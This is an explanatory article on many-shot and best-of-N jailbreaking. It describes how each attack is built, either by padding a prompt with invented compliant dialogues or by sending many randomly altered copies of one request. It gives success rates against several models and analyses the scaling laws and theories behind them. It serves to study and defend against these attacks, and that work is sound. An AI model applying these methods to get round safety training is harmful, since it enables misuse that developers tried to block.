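# Power-law scaling of attack success in many-shot and best-of-N jailbreaking

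## What are the two attacks, and what does it mean that their success follows a power law?

Many-shot jailbreaking and best-of-N jailbreaking are two ways of getting a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to answer harmful requests that its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published both in 2024 with outside collaborators. Neither takes much skill. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker adds more and more examples to one long prompt. In best-of-N jailbreaking, the attacker repeatedly sends the same request with random changes. Success rises with the number of examples or attempts, and the rise is regular enough to fit with a short formula called a power law. Developers can use this formula to estimate from a small attack how well a much larger one would work, and to tell whether a defence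 stops an attack or only increases the number of examples or attempts it needs.

### How models learn to refuse

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Its first training, on a huge body of text, teaches it to continue almost any kind of text, including harmful text. Developers then add safety training, usually in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model dialogues in which an assistant behaves as they want, which includes refusing dangerous requests. They adjust the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make those responses more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a second model scores them, and the developers adjust the weights to make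 low-scoring responses less probable.

Both steps change probabilities, and a response that has become improbable can still occur. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, 50 harmful requests without using any tricks. An automated judge found no harmful responses when the model answered each request once, but found them for half of the requests when the model answered each one 100 times at an ordinary randomness setting. Nguyen and colleagues read this as a sign of "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion".

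A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give a response its developers trained it not to give. The attacker usually starts with a plain harmful request and either adds text around it or alters the request itself.

### The two attacks

*Many-shot Jailbreaking*, by Anil, Durmus and colleagues, describes an attack that fills a single prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant readily complies with harmful requests, and puts the real request at the end. Each invented dialogue is one "shot". According to Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, also titled *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the model still refuses when given a handful of shots, but with a very large number (the experiments went up to 256) it tends to follow the examples and answer. The attack became practical only when models began to accept long prompts. The limit was around 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023,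 and within about a year some models accepted a million or more. The attack relies on in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt with no change to its weights. People use the same ability when they show a model a few sample translations before asking for another.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that sends a model randomly altered versions of one request, one at a time, until a response counts as harmful or N attempts have been made. The alterations, such as changes in capitalisation, leave the meaning recognisable. For text, the paper sets N at 10,000. The same procedure works on requests in images and speech, with changes of font or pitch instead of spelling. The attack needs no long prompt, and each attempt starts afresh. The model therefore does not learn from earlier attempts as it does from the shots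 in a long prompt, and more attempts help only by giving the attacker more chances of a harmful response.

### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate, or ASR. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), the name is misleading because it suggests the share of attacks that succeed. ASR is actually the share of a set of harmful requests on which the attacker succeeds, and it depends heavily on the number of attempts allowed. If each attempt on a request has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A 1% chance per attempt therefore gives about a 60% chance of at least one success in 90 attempts.

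Researchers measure attack success in different ways. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists three conventions: averaging over all attempts, counting a request as broken if any of N attempts succeeds (ASR@N), and counting it as broken if any of several attack variants succeeds. Mixing these conventions can make a comparison meaningless. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another scored 31%. The published conclusion was that the first attack was more effective, but that attack had 392 responses per request to choose from, and the other had one. The best-of-N work uses ASR@N throughout and plots it against N, so readers can at least see how many attempts each result reflects.

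Measuring ASR also requires a judge to decide which responses are harmful. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, or another language model, and the choice of judge can affect the ASR more than the attack does. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and got an ASR of 96.0% when they counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The ASR fell to 2.7% when a language model checked whether the response was specific and convincing. Of the 50 responses they examined, 31 merely translated the request back into English.

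Repeated attempts give a judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand would, over 1,000 attempts, report a false success on about 63% of requests. For that reason, Hughes and colleagues had people review every response that their automated judge flagged, though they used a lenient standard that counted relevant information even if it was incomplete. To measure ASR, Anil and colleagues used a classifier that agreed with human labels about 98% of the time on 2,000 examples.

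### The two formulas

A power law is a relation of the form y = A·x^(−b). Multiplying x by a given factor always divides y by the same amount. If b is 0.5, quadrupling x halves y, whether x goes from 1 to 4 or from 100 to 400. Exponential decay is much faster in the long run, because y halves each time x increases by a fixed amount. Taking logarithms of both sides of the power law gives log y = log A − b·log x, so it appears as a straight line sloping down when both axes are logarithmic, with each step multiplying the value by ten. Researchers usually spot a power law by plotting their data this way.

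For many-shot jailbreaking, the y in question is not the ASR. An attack can get a good deal stronger before it produces its first success, and the ASR stays at zero all that time. So Anil and colleagues take a harmful answer written in advance and compute how probable the model makes it. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, often a minute number, and they work with minus its (natural) logarithm. This is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL. An NLL of 0 means certainty, an NLL of 1 means a probability of about 37%, and lower always means more likely. The fitted curve is

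−E[log P(harmful response | n shots)] = C·n^(−α) + K

where n is the number of shots and E stands for an average over many requests and many selections of examples.

The NLL measures how unlikely the model is to produce one particular wording of an answer. For test questions that ask for a yes or a no, this is close to a direct measure of how often the model misbehaves. For answers of a paragraph or more, the NLL is several hundred even at shot counts where the model already complies with a fair share of requests, because it leaves out every other wording of the same harmful answer.

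Hughes and colleagues fit ASR@N itself:

−log(ASR@N) = a·N^(−b)

−log(ASR) is about 3 at an ASR of 5% and about 0.7 at 50%. When the ASR is close to 100%, −log(ASR) almost equals the share of requests on which the attack has not yet succeeded. At an ASR of 90%, for example, it is 0.105, and that share is 0.10.

The constants C and a determine the intercept, which is the height of the line at one shot or one attempt, where the logarithm on the horizontal axis is zero. Both vertical axes measure how far the attacker is from succeeding, so a higher line is safer, whereas in most plots of attacks higher means more success. Anil and colleagues describe the intercept as the likelihood of a harmful response with no examples, which is slightly imprecise because their formula has no finite value at n = 0. They also tried a variant that is finite there, C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, which has one more fitted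 constant, n_c.

The exponents α and b set the slope, which is how quickly the attack improves with extra shots or attempts. K is a floor that the NLL never drops below, however many shots the attacker adds. On logarithmic axes, a positive K makes the straight line flatten out.

### A worked example

Suppose C = 10, α = 0.5 and K = 0 (values chosen for convenience, not measured), and the harmful answer is a single word. With one shot, the NLL is 10, a probability of about 0.005%. With 100 shots, the NLL is 10/√100 = 1, a probability of about 37%.

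If more safety training doubles C to 20, the one-shot probability falls from about 1 in 22,000 to about 1 in 485 million. Anyone testing the model with single examples would think the problem was solved, but an attacker only needs a prompt four times as long, with 400 shots, to bring the NLL back to 1.

| Shots | C = 10, slope 0.5 | C = 20, slope 0.5 | C = 10, slope 0.25 | C = 10, slope 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
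| 1 | 10 (0.005%) | 20 (0.0000002%) | 10 (0.005%) | 10 (0.005%) |
| 100 | 1 (37%) | 2 (14%) | 3.2 (4%) | 10 (0.005%) |
| 400 | 0.5 (61%) | 1 (37%) | 2.2 (11%) | 10 (0.005%) |
| 10,000 | 0.1 (90%) | 0.2 (82%) | 1 (37%) | 10 (0.005%) |

*NLL of the harmful answer, with its probability in brackets, for K = 0.*

If a defence multiplies C by m, the attacker needs n′ shots to get the same effect as n shots before, where m·C·n′^(−α) = C·n^(−α), and so n′ = m^(1/α)·n. Doubling C therefore multiplies the required shots by 4 if the slope is 0.5, and by 16 if it is 0.25, so raising the intercept helps the defender more when the curve is shallow. This can be a good defence if the model cannot accept prompts that long or the attacker cannot pay for them, but Anil and colleagues describe it as only a delay.

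Changing the slope has a larger effect. Halving α from 0.5 to 0.25 doesn't change the one-shot probability, but the attacker now needs 10,000 shots instead of 100 to reach an NLL of 1. With a slope of zero, extra shots don't help the attacker, which is the outcome Anil and colleagues would like from a defence. Raising the floor, K, would also help. With K = 2 and the other numbers at their original values, 100 shots give an NLL of 3, and no number of shots gets the probability above about 14%.

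The same arithmetic applies to best-of-N. With a = 3 and b = 0.3, the formula gives an ASR of 5% for one attempt, 47% for 100 and 83% for 10,000. Hughes and colleagues start their fitting routine from these values of a and b, so they are again not results. Doubling a would multiply the attempts needed for any given ASR by 2^(1/0.3), or about ten.

### Two kinds of average

The left-hand sides of these similar-looking formulas average over requests in different ways. The many-shot formula takes the logarithm for each request and then averages the logarithms, whereas the best-of-N formula averages the success probabilities first and then takes the logarithm of the result. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-of-N order explicit by writing out the sum.

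The difference can be large. Suppose there are only two requests, and the attack succeeds with probability 0.9 on one and 0.0001 on the other. The average of the two negative logarithms is about 4.7, which on its own would suggest a success probability of around 1%. The average of the two probabilities is 45%, and its negative logarithm is 0.8. A single request on which the attack almost always fails can therefore keep the many-shot curve high almost by itself, whereas on the best-of-N curve it counts as one failure among the rest. So a C of 10 and an a of 3 are not on the same scale, and a slope from one formula can't show which attack is more dangerous. For the same reason, a floor of K = 2 does not cap the success probability of every request at 14%, since some can be well above that if others are far below.

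The best-of-N formula also has no K, so taken literally, it implies that the ASR rises toward 100% as the attacker makes more attempts. Hughes and colleagues say that the attack may eventually break any request, but they also ask for tests at much larger N. The implication depends on the power law, and *Escaping Alignment* (2026), which models the attack with ideas from physics, predicts that best-of-N success does not follow a clean power law.

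## How does success grow with the number of examples in the prompt?

Anil and colleagues made the first measurements by attacking five models: Anthropic's Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, and Mistral 7B, a small open model from the French company Mistral. Most of their experiments used Claude 2.0.

The team generated hundreds of harmful dialogues with a "helpful-only" model, which has been trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. They shuffled the question-and-answer pairs and formatted them as a conversation between a user and the assistant under attack. This basic form of the attack requires a developer interface, because chat products such as ChatGPT do not let users write the assistant's side of the conversation.

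"Many-shot Jailbreaking" used three kinds of test. The malicious-use tests are requests for help with things like disinformation or weapons. The personality tests are yes-or-no questions that check the model for traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. The insult tests are harmless questions (one is from a user who wants to buy a guitar), and the attack succeeds if the model replies with abuse.

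### Counting successes

On the malicious-use tests, Claude 2.0 gave harmful responses at these rates:

| Examples in the prompt | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 6% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 4% | 18% | 8% | 12% |
| 64 | 14% | 37% | 33% | 31% |
| 128 | 29% | 51% | 64% | 40% |
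| 205 | 39% | 73% | 68% | 57% |

*Attack success rate on Claude 2.0, rounded, from Anil and colleagues.*

Anil and colleagues summarize their results by saying that the attack fails completely with 5 examples and works consistently with 256. The table supports the first claim, but the second is generous, since the model still refuses most requests about violence at 256 examples. The summary also doesn't fit the insult tests, where the success rate passes 50% at around 8 examples and 90% at 256. How many examples an attacker needs therefore depends heavily on what the attacker wants. On the psychopathy questions, around 128 examples were enough to make all five models give the harmful answer nearly every time.

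The longest malicious-use prompts ran to nearly 70,000 tokens, and the team saw no plateau in attack success up to that length. The results for three of the four categories in the paper's table support this. The result for discrimination is less clear, because the success rate nearly doubled between 64 and 128 examples and then rose by only three percentage points. The paper has no error bars, but every rate in the table is a multiple of 1/256, which implies 256 requests per category and a margin of error of about six percentage points either way for a rate near 50%.

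### Measuring progress before the first success

For illegal or regulated goods, prompts with 1, 2, 4 and 8 examples produced no successes, but the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a harmful answer fell throughout that range. On logarithmic axes, the NLL falls in a nearly straight line for all four categories, with similar slopes despite their very different content.

These lines are shallow. Between 1 and 64 examples, the NLL on Claude 2.0 stays between roughly 400 and 560, so the slope is below about 0.1. With a slope of 0.08, doubling the number of examples lowers the NLL by only about 5%. But at an NLL of 500, that is a drop of 25, which makes the exact answer being scored about 70 billion times more likely. The success rate can therefore climb from under 1% to 37% even when the line looks almost flat.

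The psychopathy questions have one-word answers, and the NLL has to fall close to zero for the success rate to approach 100%. On these questions, all five models followed a straight line once the prompt had enough examples. The line fits the first few examples less well. The variant formula with the constant n_c fits them better, although Anil and colleagues concede that this may be only because it has an extra constant.

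Some of the smoothness comes from the method. A single run of the model over a long prompt gives the NLL of every answer in it, so the points for 20 and 21 examples come from largely the same text. This reduces noise, but it also means neighbouring points are not independent evidence for the line.

The method also needs the model's probabilities. Google did not provide them for its models, so Anil and colleagues left those models out. Later studies of closed models have mostly had to count successes instead.

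### What raises the line and what tilts it

A prompt full of "user" and "assistant" labels is easy to detect, so the team tested whether the attack depends on them. They swapped the two labels, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". On the insult tests, these changes shifted the intercept of the power law but barely changed its slope. If anything, the attack got stronger, possibly because safety training had not covered such formats.

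To see why, they looked at the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. They used 1,000 ordinary conversations to calculate the average difference between the activations at the "assistant" and "user" labels. They then gave the model conversations in which unrelated words replaced these labels. Over the first few exchanges, the activations at each word came to resemble those at the label it had replaced. The model had learned the new format from the prompt, much as it learns the harmful behaviour.

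The result about slopes may not extend beyond insults. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) reports a similar comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, with invented labels replacing the model's built-in role markers. On insults, the slope was the same with both kinds of label, as in the original work. On three sets of harmful questions, the invented labels made the slope flatter by more than the margin of error. They also made the attack weaker on all four sets, whereas Anil and colleagues had found it slightly stronger. A defender who can force attackers to use unfamiliar labels may therefore gain more than the 2024 paper suggests, at least on this model.

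In the original experiments, Anil and colleagues attacked several sizes of model from the Claude 2.0 family and found that the larger ones had steeper lines, so they needed fewer examples to reach the same probability of a harmful answer. In Anthropic's account of the work, they suggest that this is because larger models tend to be better at learning from examples in general. If so, the most capable models would also be the easiest to attack in this way.

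This pattern does not always hold. On two ordinary question sets, one about common misconceptions and one of school mathematics, the same team got a good fit from a formula in which model size changes only the floor, not the slope. That formula did not fit the psychopathy questions. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) attacked two families of open models with very long prompts. The largest Llama model was by far the most vulnerable in its family, but among three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the smallest was the most vulnerable. Models in one family can differ in safety training as well as size, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of size.

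### Examples on a different topic

An attacker who wants dangerous information usually has no examples of it to put in the prompt, so the attack would be much harder if the examples had to match the request. Anil and colleagues tested this with requests from the deception category. The attack failed when all the examples came from the discrimination category, but examples from every category except deception worked about as well as matching ones.

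Deception was a favourable case for the attack. When the team held out each of the four categories in turn, the mismatch weakened the attack in most of them, though success still rose steadily with the number of examples. They conclude that a long and varied enough prompt might work as a "universal" jailbreak, the same text for any request. The data make this plausible, but four broad categories of misuse are limited evidence for such a general claim.

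Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent advantage in mixing topics when they tested prompts built from six single topics and from a mixture on the same 50 requests. They suspect the results differ because their examples came mostly from public datasets that may have been in a model's training data, whereas Anil and colleagues generated new ones. Their figures still partly match the 2024 result. At full length, prompts about discrimination, the topic that failed in 2024, were the least effective of the six on Llama 3.1 70B (43%, against 78% to 100% for the others) and on Qwen2.5 14B. Some narrow topics may therefore transfer badly and others well, which Anil and colleagues could not have detected because their main 2024 test included only one narrow topic.

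### Combining attacks, and a second test

Many-shot jailbreaking can also be combined with other jailbreaks. Anil and colleagues added a known wording trick to every example and to the final request, and the success rate on regulated goods rose at every prompt length. Because the lines are so shallow, lowering them by about 5% helps an attacker as much as doubling the number of examples.

A different kind of attack uses a program to compute, from a model's internals, a string of tokens that makes compliance more likely. Adding such a string helped enormously when the prompt had no examples, but much less when it had many. The researchers guessed that the string's effect depended on its position in the prompt. When they computed a string specifically for prompts with ten examples, its effect no longer varied much with the prompt's length.

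Part of the team then repeated the main experiment with separate code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests with a standard way of scoring responses. They used 200 of its requests, with Claude 2.0 as the target and GPT-4 as the judge. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on 31% of requests, compared with 2% for the best earlier attack tested on Claude 2.0 in HarmBench. Combining many-shot jailbreaking with other attacks raised the success rate to around 40%.

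The 31% is well below the 46% average for the four malicious-use categories at the same length. The team thinks the 31% may be an underestimate, because HarmBench has few distinct requests in some categories. Those categories supplied the fewest examples for the prompts, and the attack did worst on them. The requests and the judge also differed between the two experiments, so the gap is not surprising. In both experiments, success rose steadily with the number of examples.

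### Later models and longer prompts

Only one of the later studies fits a curve to the NLL, as the original did. Ackerman and Panickssery tracked the NLL on Llama 3.1 8B from 0 to 48 examples and again found a power law, but unlike the original they gave confidence intervals for the slopes. They averaged the NLL per token, so their slopes and intercepts are not comparable with the earlier ones. Their result is a useful confirmation on a newer model, though Panickssery was also an author of the 2024 paper. It doesn't test long prompts, since 48 examples is less than a fifth of the original range.

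For long prompts the main source is Kim and colleagues, who went up to 128,000 tokens. They chose 50 requests that models reliably refuse, shuffled the examples five times, and had GPT-4o judge the responses. They report success rates at each length and fit no curve. These are the rates when the prompt opened with an ordinary instruction to be a helpful chatbot:

| Model | 64 examples | 128 | 256 | 512 (about 128,000 tokens) |
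|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 2% | 10% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0% | 2% | 0% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2% | 6% | 4% | 78% |

*Attack success rate, rounded, from Kim and colleagues.*

This is very different from the steady climb on Claude 2.0. Someone who had tested Llama 3.1 70B with up to 256 examples would have predicted a success rate of a few per cent at 512, which is more than 70 points too low. When a role-play instruction, itself a kind of jailbreak, preceded the examples, the results on the same model were even more erratic. Success reached 49% with two examples, stayed at 5% or below from 16 to 256, and jumped to 88% at 512.

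Kim and colleagues argue that the length of the prompt matters more than the number of examples in it. When they filled 128,000 tokens with 128 long examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones, the attack succeeded against Llama 3.1 70B at similar rates (88%, 85% and 80%). With 128 medium examples, a quarter of that length, the rate was 4%. This is good evidence that something changes near the model's context limit, but weaker evidence that length explains the success rates of shorter prompts, because 128 short examples, a much shorter prompt than 128 medium ones, had a rate of 68%.

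They also question whether the model learns harmful behaviour from the examples, since prompts full of harmless questions and answers also led Llama models to comply, often at higher rates. Their tables support this doubt for short prompts, but the full-length results are evidence against it. On Llama 3.1 70B, full-length prompts with harmful examples succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 33% for harmless ones. Harmful content seems to matter a good deal at that length, even if it is not the whole explanation.

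Kim and colleagues' objection to the NLL is more serious. On Llama 3.1 8B, the NLL fell steadily as they added examples, while the success rate stayed near zero. Anil and colleagues could reply that they use the NLL because it registers progress before the first success, but in this experiment no success followed, even at the longest prompt. Kim and colleagues add that the NLL tends to fall in any long context, harmful or not. If so, part of the measured decline is unrelated to any weakening of safety training, and separating the two effects would require a comparison with how likely a refusal becomes on the same prompts. The objection has much less force for the yes-or-no personality tests, where a higher probability for one answer leaves less for the other, so the evidence for a power law in many-shot jailbreaking is strongest in the tests that least resemble a real attack.

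*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent figures for undefended models. Success generally rose between 32 and 256 examples, reaching 10.7% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on the open model DeepSeek-V3. For two stronger closed models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the paper gives only one many-shot rate per set of requests, each about 10% with 32 examples. That number of examples is in some doubt, because the rates listed for two other models at 32 examples reappear in the text as their rates with more examples. Chen and colleagues did not fit a curve either.

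If these figures are roughly right, newer models resist many-shot jailbreaking much better than Claude 2.0 did at similar lengths. It is also no longer the strongest attack. On one set of requests, a method that escalates gradually over several turns succeeded every time against GPT-4o, while many-shot jailbreaking succeeded 10% of the time. We can't tell from success rates alone whether developers have made the line flatter or only higher, which determines whether longer prompts would bring the old success rates back.

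The studies also disagree about Llama 3.1 8B. Long prompts never jailbroke it in the experiment with the helpful-chatbot instruction, but Chen and colleagues got a success rate of 63.5%, and Ackerman and Panickssery found it highly vulnerable at 48 examples. Formatting is one possible reason. Kim and colleagues wrote the speakers' names as plain text, and Ackerman and Panickssery found that omitting the model's own role markers was enough to stop the attack on three of their four test sets. The choice of requests may also matter, since Kim and colleagues kept only requests that models clearly refuse. Without such details, a success rate for many-shot jailbreaking is hard to interpret, even when the model and the number of examples are the same.

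All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and none of the tests used prompts close to the longest that models now accept. 256 examples of the length Anil and colleagues used would fill less than a tenth of a million-token prompt.

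## Why do more examples work so predictably?

Anil and colleagues think that many-shot jailbreaking is ordinary in-context learning, applied to a task that developers have trained the model to refuse. If they are right, the power law does not depend on the content being harmful, and harmless tasks should follow one too.

Anil and colleagues checked this on six public question sets: LogiQA (logical reasoning), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), TriviaQA, CommonsenseQA, and CREAK (true-or-false claims about well-known things). On all six, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the right answer followed a power law in the number of examples. Researchers already knew that context helps in general. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) starts from the observation that models predict tokens late in a text better than early ones.

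The team calls the result "some evidence" for a shared mechanism, which seems about right. They ran the harmless tasks on the base model of Anthropic's Claude 2.0, before any safety training, so the comparison is between different models as well as different tasks. Power laws are also common in machine learning, and two processes can have curves of the same shape without sharing a mechanism.

The hypothesis matters for defences because, if the same parts of a model learn both translation and harmful compliance from a prompt, a developer who disables one may damage the other. Harmful compliance may well depend on in-context learning, but later experiments suggest that it is at least partly separable from learning harmless tasks. Ackerman and Panickssery flattened the many-shot curve of a small model by fine-tuning it, and the model could still learn a harmless task from examples. In *What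 Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) began every example answer with the same fixed phrase and checked whether models copied it. Llama 3.1 8B copied a neutral phrase in 87% of its refusals, so it was learning the format from the examples while still declining to do what they showed. Google's Gemma 4 31B almost never copied the phrase when it refused. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, hardly became more compliant with up to 128 examples.

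### A simplified model of the machinery

Language models process text in layers, and components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier place where the current token appeared and copies what came next. Anil and colleagues analysed a simplified model built around a head of this general kind. It works in three stages:

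1. The early layers compress each example into a list of numbers, stored at the example's last token.
2. One attention head averages these lists over all n examples.
3. The remaining layers answer the final question using only the question and that average.

The power law comes from the averaging. An average over n randomly chosen examples differs from the average over all possible examples by an error of typical size 1/√n. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so to a first approximation they have no effect on the expected success probability. What is left is proportional to the square of the error, which gives

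expected success with n examples ≈ limit + c/n

where c is a constant. This is an approach to a limit with an exponent of 1. A second mechanism gives the same exponent. Attention heads also pay some attention to a marker at the start of the text, which tells them nothing about the task, and its share of the attention shrinks roughly as 1/n. As long as the limiting probability is above zero, the NLL approaches its own limit at the same rate.

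Anil and colleagues left testing both mechanisms to future work, and neither fits their measurements well. A 1/n law closes half of the remaining gap each time the number of examples doubles, so the curve should flatten quickly. On the malicious-use tests, the NLL instead fell by a similar percentage with each doubling, up to 64 examples. An exponent fixed at 1 also can't explain why larger models had steeper lines. The averaging mechanism doesn't guarantee that more examples help the attacker, because the sign of c depends on how the later layers respond to small errors. It shows that a transformer could produce a power law, but it doesn't explain the ones that Anil and colleagues found.

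### Examples as evidence

Another explanation starts from how an ideal learner would behave, rather than from the model's internal workings. According to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), a model trained on many kinds of text treats a prompt as evidence about which kind it is reading. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a formula for the curve in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*.

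Suppose the model could be doing any of M tasks, such as "answer as a safe assistant" or "answer as an assistant that complies with everything". Before it sees any examples, it gives task m a prior probability ρ_m. Under task m, an example like those in the prompt has probability p_m. The derivation takes three steps:

1. If the examples are independent, the probability of seeing n of them under task m is p_m^n.
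2. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of task m after n examples (the posterior) is proportional to the prior times this quantity, ρ_m·p_m^n. Dividing by the sum over all tasks makes the posteriors add up to 1.
3. The probability of one more such example is the average of the p_m, weighted by the posteriors.

The result is

P(next example | n examples) = Σ ρ_m·p_m^(n+1) / Σ ρ_m·p_m^n

Arora and colleagues get this simple form by treating all examples as identical. They then replace n with s·n, where s is a fitted "efficiency" (K in their paper), because real examples contain many tokens and some are more informative than others.

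With only two tasks, harmful and safe, the formula is easier to read as odds, meaning the probability of one task divided by the probability of the other:

odds of harmful task after n shots = (ρ_harmful / ρ_safe) · (p_harmful / p_safe)^(s·n)

Each shot multiplies the odds by the same factor. Safety training could lower the prior odds or the factor, which determines how fast the odds grow. It could also lower p_harmful, the highest probability a harmful answer can reach with any number of shots.

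### What a lower prior costs the attacker

Suppose each shot multiplies the odds of the harmful task by 1.2. If the prior odds are 1 in 1,000, the odds become even after 38 shots, because 1.2^38 is about 1,000. Now suppose safety training cuts the prior odds a millionfold, to 1 in a billion. The attacker then needs about 76 more shots (log(1,000,000)/log(1.2)), for a total of 114. Another millionfold cut would add another 76. At the shot length used on Claude 2.0, 76 shots take fewer than 30,000 tokens.

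Under a power law, the attacker needs a multiple of the original number of shots rather than a fixed number of extra shots. The table compares the two laws, both starting from a 1 in 22,000 probability of a harmful answer after one shot. Its values hold if that answer is certain under the harmful task and impossible under the safe one.

| Probability after one shot | Bayesian law, 50% success | Bayesian law, 90% success | Power law, 50% success | Power law, 90% success |
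|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 22,000 | 56 | 68 | 208 | 9,000 |
| A million times lower | 132 | 144 | 1,180 | 51,000 |
| A million million times lower | 207 | 219 | 2,950 | 128,000 |

*Shots needed to give the harmful answer a probability of 50% or 90%, rounded. In the Bayesian law each shot multiplies the odds by 1.2; the power law has a slope of 0.5 and no floor.*

Under the Bayesian law, the first millionfold cut adds 76 shots, whatever success rate the attacker wants. Under the power law, it multiplies the number of shots by 5.7, which means about 970 extra shots for 50% success and 42,000 for 90%. The same safety training could therefore be almost useless or quite useful, depending on which law is right. Once the harmful task has become more likely than the safe one, the remaining chance of a safe answer shrinks exponentially under the Bayesian law but slowly under the power law.

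### How well the Bayesian law fits

Arora and colleagues first tested their law on small models that they trained from scratch on artificial text. The text came from five random generators, each with its own statistical patterns, and the model had to work out from the prompt which generator was in use. The experimenters drew equally from all five generators, so they knew the true prior. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, as they should have been. Longer examples also had a higher fitted efficiency, which makes sense because they carry more information.

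When the team fitted each law to the whole curve, the two had nearly the same average error, 0.0279 for the Bayesian law and 0.0274 for the power law (as fractions of the average probability). When they fitted only the first 5% of the curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law did better, with an error of 0.049 against 0.062 for the power law.

That advantage is fragile. With only the first 10% of the curve, the power law had slightly lower average error (0.042 against 0.044), and it stayed slightly ahead with 20% and 50%. The result also depends on a simplification the team made, forcing some of the full Bayesian law's many constants to be equal because they can't be read directly from the data. Without this step, the extrapolation error was 0.182, the worst of any law they tried. The test should also have favored the Bayesian law, because the text came from a handful of distinct generators,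 which is the situation the theory describes.

The team then fitted the laws to seven real models from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama families, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The average errors were 0.163 for the Bayesian law and 0.168 for the power law, and most differences between the laws they compared were not statistically significant. Both laws fitted well on yes-or-no personality questions but badly on a many-shot jailbreaking test made from HarmBench requests, where typical errors ranged from about 20% to more than 100% of the average probability.

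Arora and colleagues also argue that the simplified attention model must be wrong, because laws that level off at both ends of the curve fit real models better than a plain power law, which levels off only at the far end. The differences in fit are too small to prove this, and the mismatch in exponents is a better reason to doubt the simplified model.

Long answers are also a problem for the two-task version of the law. Under this version, an answer's NLL can fall by at most −log(ρ_harmful), which happens when the model becomes certain of the harmful task. A drop of 50 would require a prior below 1 in 10^21, yet on Claude 2.0 the NLL of paragraph-length answers fell by about that much over a few doublings of the number of examples. Much of the drop probably came from the model learning the style and wording of the answers. Arora and colleagues mostly avoid this problem in their jailbreaking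 test by scoring only a stock opening phrase.

### What safety training changed in Llama

Because the fitted constants are meant to be interpretable, Arora and colleagues used them to compare Llama 3.1 8B Base, which has had no safety training, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has. Instruct had a lower prior for the harmful behaviour on the jailbreaking test and all three personality tests, but its posterior still rose close to certainty with enough examples. The researchers conclude that alignment "merely" lowers the prior probability of harmful behaviour and leaves the model just as able to learn it from a prompt.

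Their tables complicate this. On the personality tests, the fitted efficiency fell from between 0.11 and 0.16 in Base to between 0.03 and 0.07 in Instruct, so each example seems to count for less than half as much. But the speed of learning also depends on the probability that each task gave to its own answers, which rose from about 0.6 to nearly 1 and could make each example more informative. Efficiency also fell on CREAK, which is harmless, so the change may have nothing to do with safety. On the jailbreaking test, efficiency more than doubled, while the probability of the compliant opening under the harmful task fell from 0.85 to 0.39, which lowers the ceiling on the attack rather than the prior.

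The artificial models behaved similarly. A little fine-tuning on one of the five generators mostly shifted the prior towards it. More fine-tuning also changed the probabilities within each task, as did a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. Arora and colleagues suggest that safety training may change mainly the prior because developers use so little computing power for it compared with pretraining. Llama's safety training fairly clearly lowered the prior and did not stop the attack. The claim that it changed only the prior rests on one small model, and the fitted constants don't support that claim.

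### Order and content

The Bayesian law predicts, without any curve fitting, that shuffling the examples should make no difference, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. Dai and Patel tested prompts with 32 harmful examples and 32 harmless ones, all showing a compliant assistant. Compliance with a final harmful request was higher when the harmful examples came last than when they came first, by about 35 percentage points for Gemma 4 31B, 19 for Llama 3.1 8B and 13 for OLMo 3.1 32B, an open research model. A law based only on the number of examples can't explain this, although one that gives recent examples more weight might.

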